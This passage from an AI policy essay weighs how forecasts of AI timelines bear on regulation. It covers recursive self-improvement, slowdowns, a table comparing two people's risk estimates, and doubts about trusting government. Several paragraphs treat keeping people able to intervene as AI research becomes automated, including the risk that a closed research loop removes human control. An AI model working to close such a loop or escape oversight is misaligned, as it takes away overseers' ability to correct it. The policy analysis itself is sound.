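Both camps also thought that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. This matters more now that a company's internal research may be accelerating. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the best-known evidence about the pace, but Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence. The stated reason was that the details might help other companies copy Anthropic's techniques. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check a figure that has changed many people's timelines. A confidential report to a government office would at least let officials check it.

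In September 2026, Narayanan called full recursive self-improvement (RSI) a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. In his view, people do not have to supervise every task as long as they have enough chances to intervene in the process as a whole, and full RSI is a closed loop that could remove those chances. OpenAI had just written that it should not pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". Amodei's proposed speed limit has the same target, so people with very different timelines nearly agree on one restriction.

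This kind of rule suits uncertain timelines because, unlike a fixed compute threshold, it restricts nobody until full recursive self-improvement arrives, even if that is decades away.

It is hard to decide when the loop has closed. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A company could keep one employee who approves every research proposal from its AI systems without understanding any of them. The law would have to require more than that employee's signature. It could require, for example, that staff choose the direction of research, can explain each major change, and have time to stop it. An embedded evaluator could check the company's records and question those staff.

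The AI Futures Project would still have reason to worry about a nearly closed loop. If people did 5 per cent of the work, research could run up to 20 times faster without becoming fully autonomous. Narayanan thinks that last 5 per cent keeps people in control. Someone who doubts that people could understand research at that speed would want the rule to begin earlier.

### Same forecast, opposite policies

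Suppose Clara and David both see a 50 per cent chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. A legislature is considering a one-year slowdown, and officials would need strong new powers to enforce it. For simplicity, assume that a serious abuse of those powers would be as bad as an AI catastrophe.

| | Clara | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI takes over AI research by the end of 2028 | 50% | 50% |
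| Chance of catastrophe if it does, without a slowdown | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does, with a slowdown | 12% | 1.5% |
| Chance that officials seriously abuse the new powers | 1% | 3% |
| Effect of the slowdown on the total risk | Down 3 percentage points | Up 2.75 percentage points |

Clara estimates that the slowdown would prevent a catastrophe in 8 per cent of the futures where automation happens, or 4 per cent of all futures, and would add a 1 per cent risk of abuse. She would support it if she thought the chance of automation by 2028 was above 12.5 per cent, so new evidence about timelines could change her mind. David would oppose it whatever the evidence about timelines, because even if he were certain of automation, he would expect the slowdown to lower the risk of catastrophe by only half a percentage point and to carry a 3 per cent risk of abuse.

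They may disagree about alignment. Clara thinks it is hard but that an extra year of work would help a lot, while David thinks existing methods and close monitoring will nearly always be enough. A third person who thinks alignment needs decades of new science would be more frightened than Clara, but might see less value in one extra year and would want a much longer pause or none. Amodei and Lifland, who both take short timelines seriously, disagree in roughly this way about how long a slowdown has to last.

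They may also disagree about what follows automation. Clara expects automated researchers to produce superintelligence within months, while David expects them to run short of other inputs. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who thinks "data and compute bottlenecks" are obstacles to RSI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how far that would speed up improvements in AI's abilities or create severe risks.

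The balance between attack and defence matters most for decisions about access to models. Suppose Clara and David were deciding whether to release a model that was very good at hacking. Clara might think that an attacker needs to find only one hospital with unpatched software, while defenders must patch every hospital. David might answer that the owners of software can test it first and most thoroughly. They could disagree even if their forecasts of the model's abilities were identical, and the balance might differ between banks and hospitals.

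Two people who agree about everything else can favour opposite policies because they differ in how much they trust government. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that worrying about AI does not imply supporting government control, though people who do the first tend to do the second. It says officials have weak incentives to care about misalignment and often protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Lifland also has doubts about officials, but trusts AI companies even less.

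### Do short timelines call for strict regulation?

Short timelines do not always favor strict regulation, though people often assume they do. Strict rules may also be slow to take effect, and a licensing law that takes effect in 2029 would come too late for a superhuman AI researcher that arrives in 2027. A short timeline also gives officials less practice with strong powers and Congress fewer chances to correct a bad law.

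Dean Ball combines short timelines with caution about regulation. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he expected the leading laboratories to automate much of their research and engineering. He thought each laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. Yet Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) uses one of his posts to show the tension between a strong case against broad regulation in advance and risks from hacking and biology that are hard to dismiss.

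Ball may be wrong, but his position is consistent. Someone who expects a short timeline can still oppose a strict rule unless they also believe that it would start in time, that it would reduce the danger more than a milder measure, and that officials would not do more harm with it than they prevented. Clara believes all of this about a one-year slowdown. If she is right, her case is good, but it depends on these beliefs as well as the forecast.

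### Do long timelines justify doing nothing?

Governments cannot ignore AI even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, transformation is decades away. Their argument about jobs relies on the time companies take to reorganise their work, but they point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 that attackers do not have to wait for such reorganisation. A criminal can use a new model on the day it is released, while the hospital he attacks may need years to replace its software. Slow adoption can therefore delay AI's benefits and leave organisations exposed to attacks that use it.

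A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that they object only to AI safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as SB 1047. Their argument does not extend to laws about the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Distant dangers can also need early work. The AI Futures Project cites climate change and antibiotic resistance as examples. New nuclear power stations could cut emissions a lot, but a country that starts building them during a crisis may wait decades for the full effect. Doctors who overprescribed antibiotics helped create bacteria that almost no drug can now treat. The project adds that even if transformative AI is fifty years away, it would still be a problem for our children. It accepts that people should give distant risks less weight because they are harder to foresee and prevent, but says they should still give them some.

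People with long timelines are also rarely confident in them. If the chance of transformative AI is the same every year, even a 30-year median implies an 11 per cent chance that it arrives within five years, which is enough to justify the kind of low-cost preparation Winter and Bullock recommend. Fist and Khan likewise think some preparation is warranted despite uncertainty about automated research.

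A long timeline justifies opposing some measures and introducing others slowly. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2055 can reasonably oppose a compute cap in 2027 and support giving evaluators several years to improve their tests before the results can block a product, while still wanting the government to pay for security testing at hospitals this year.
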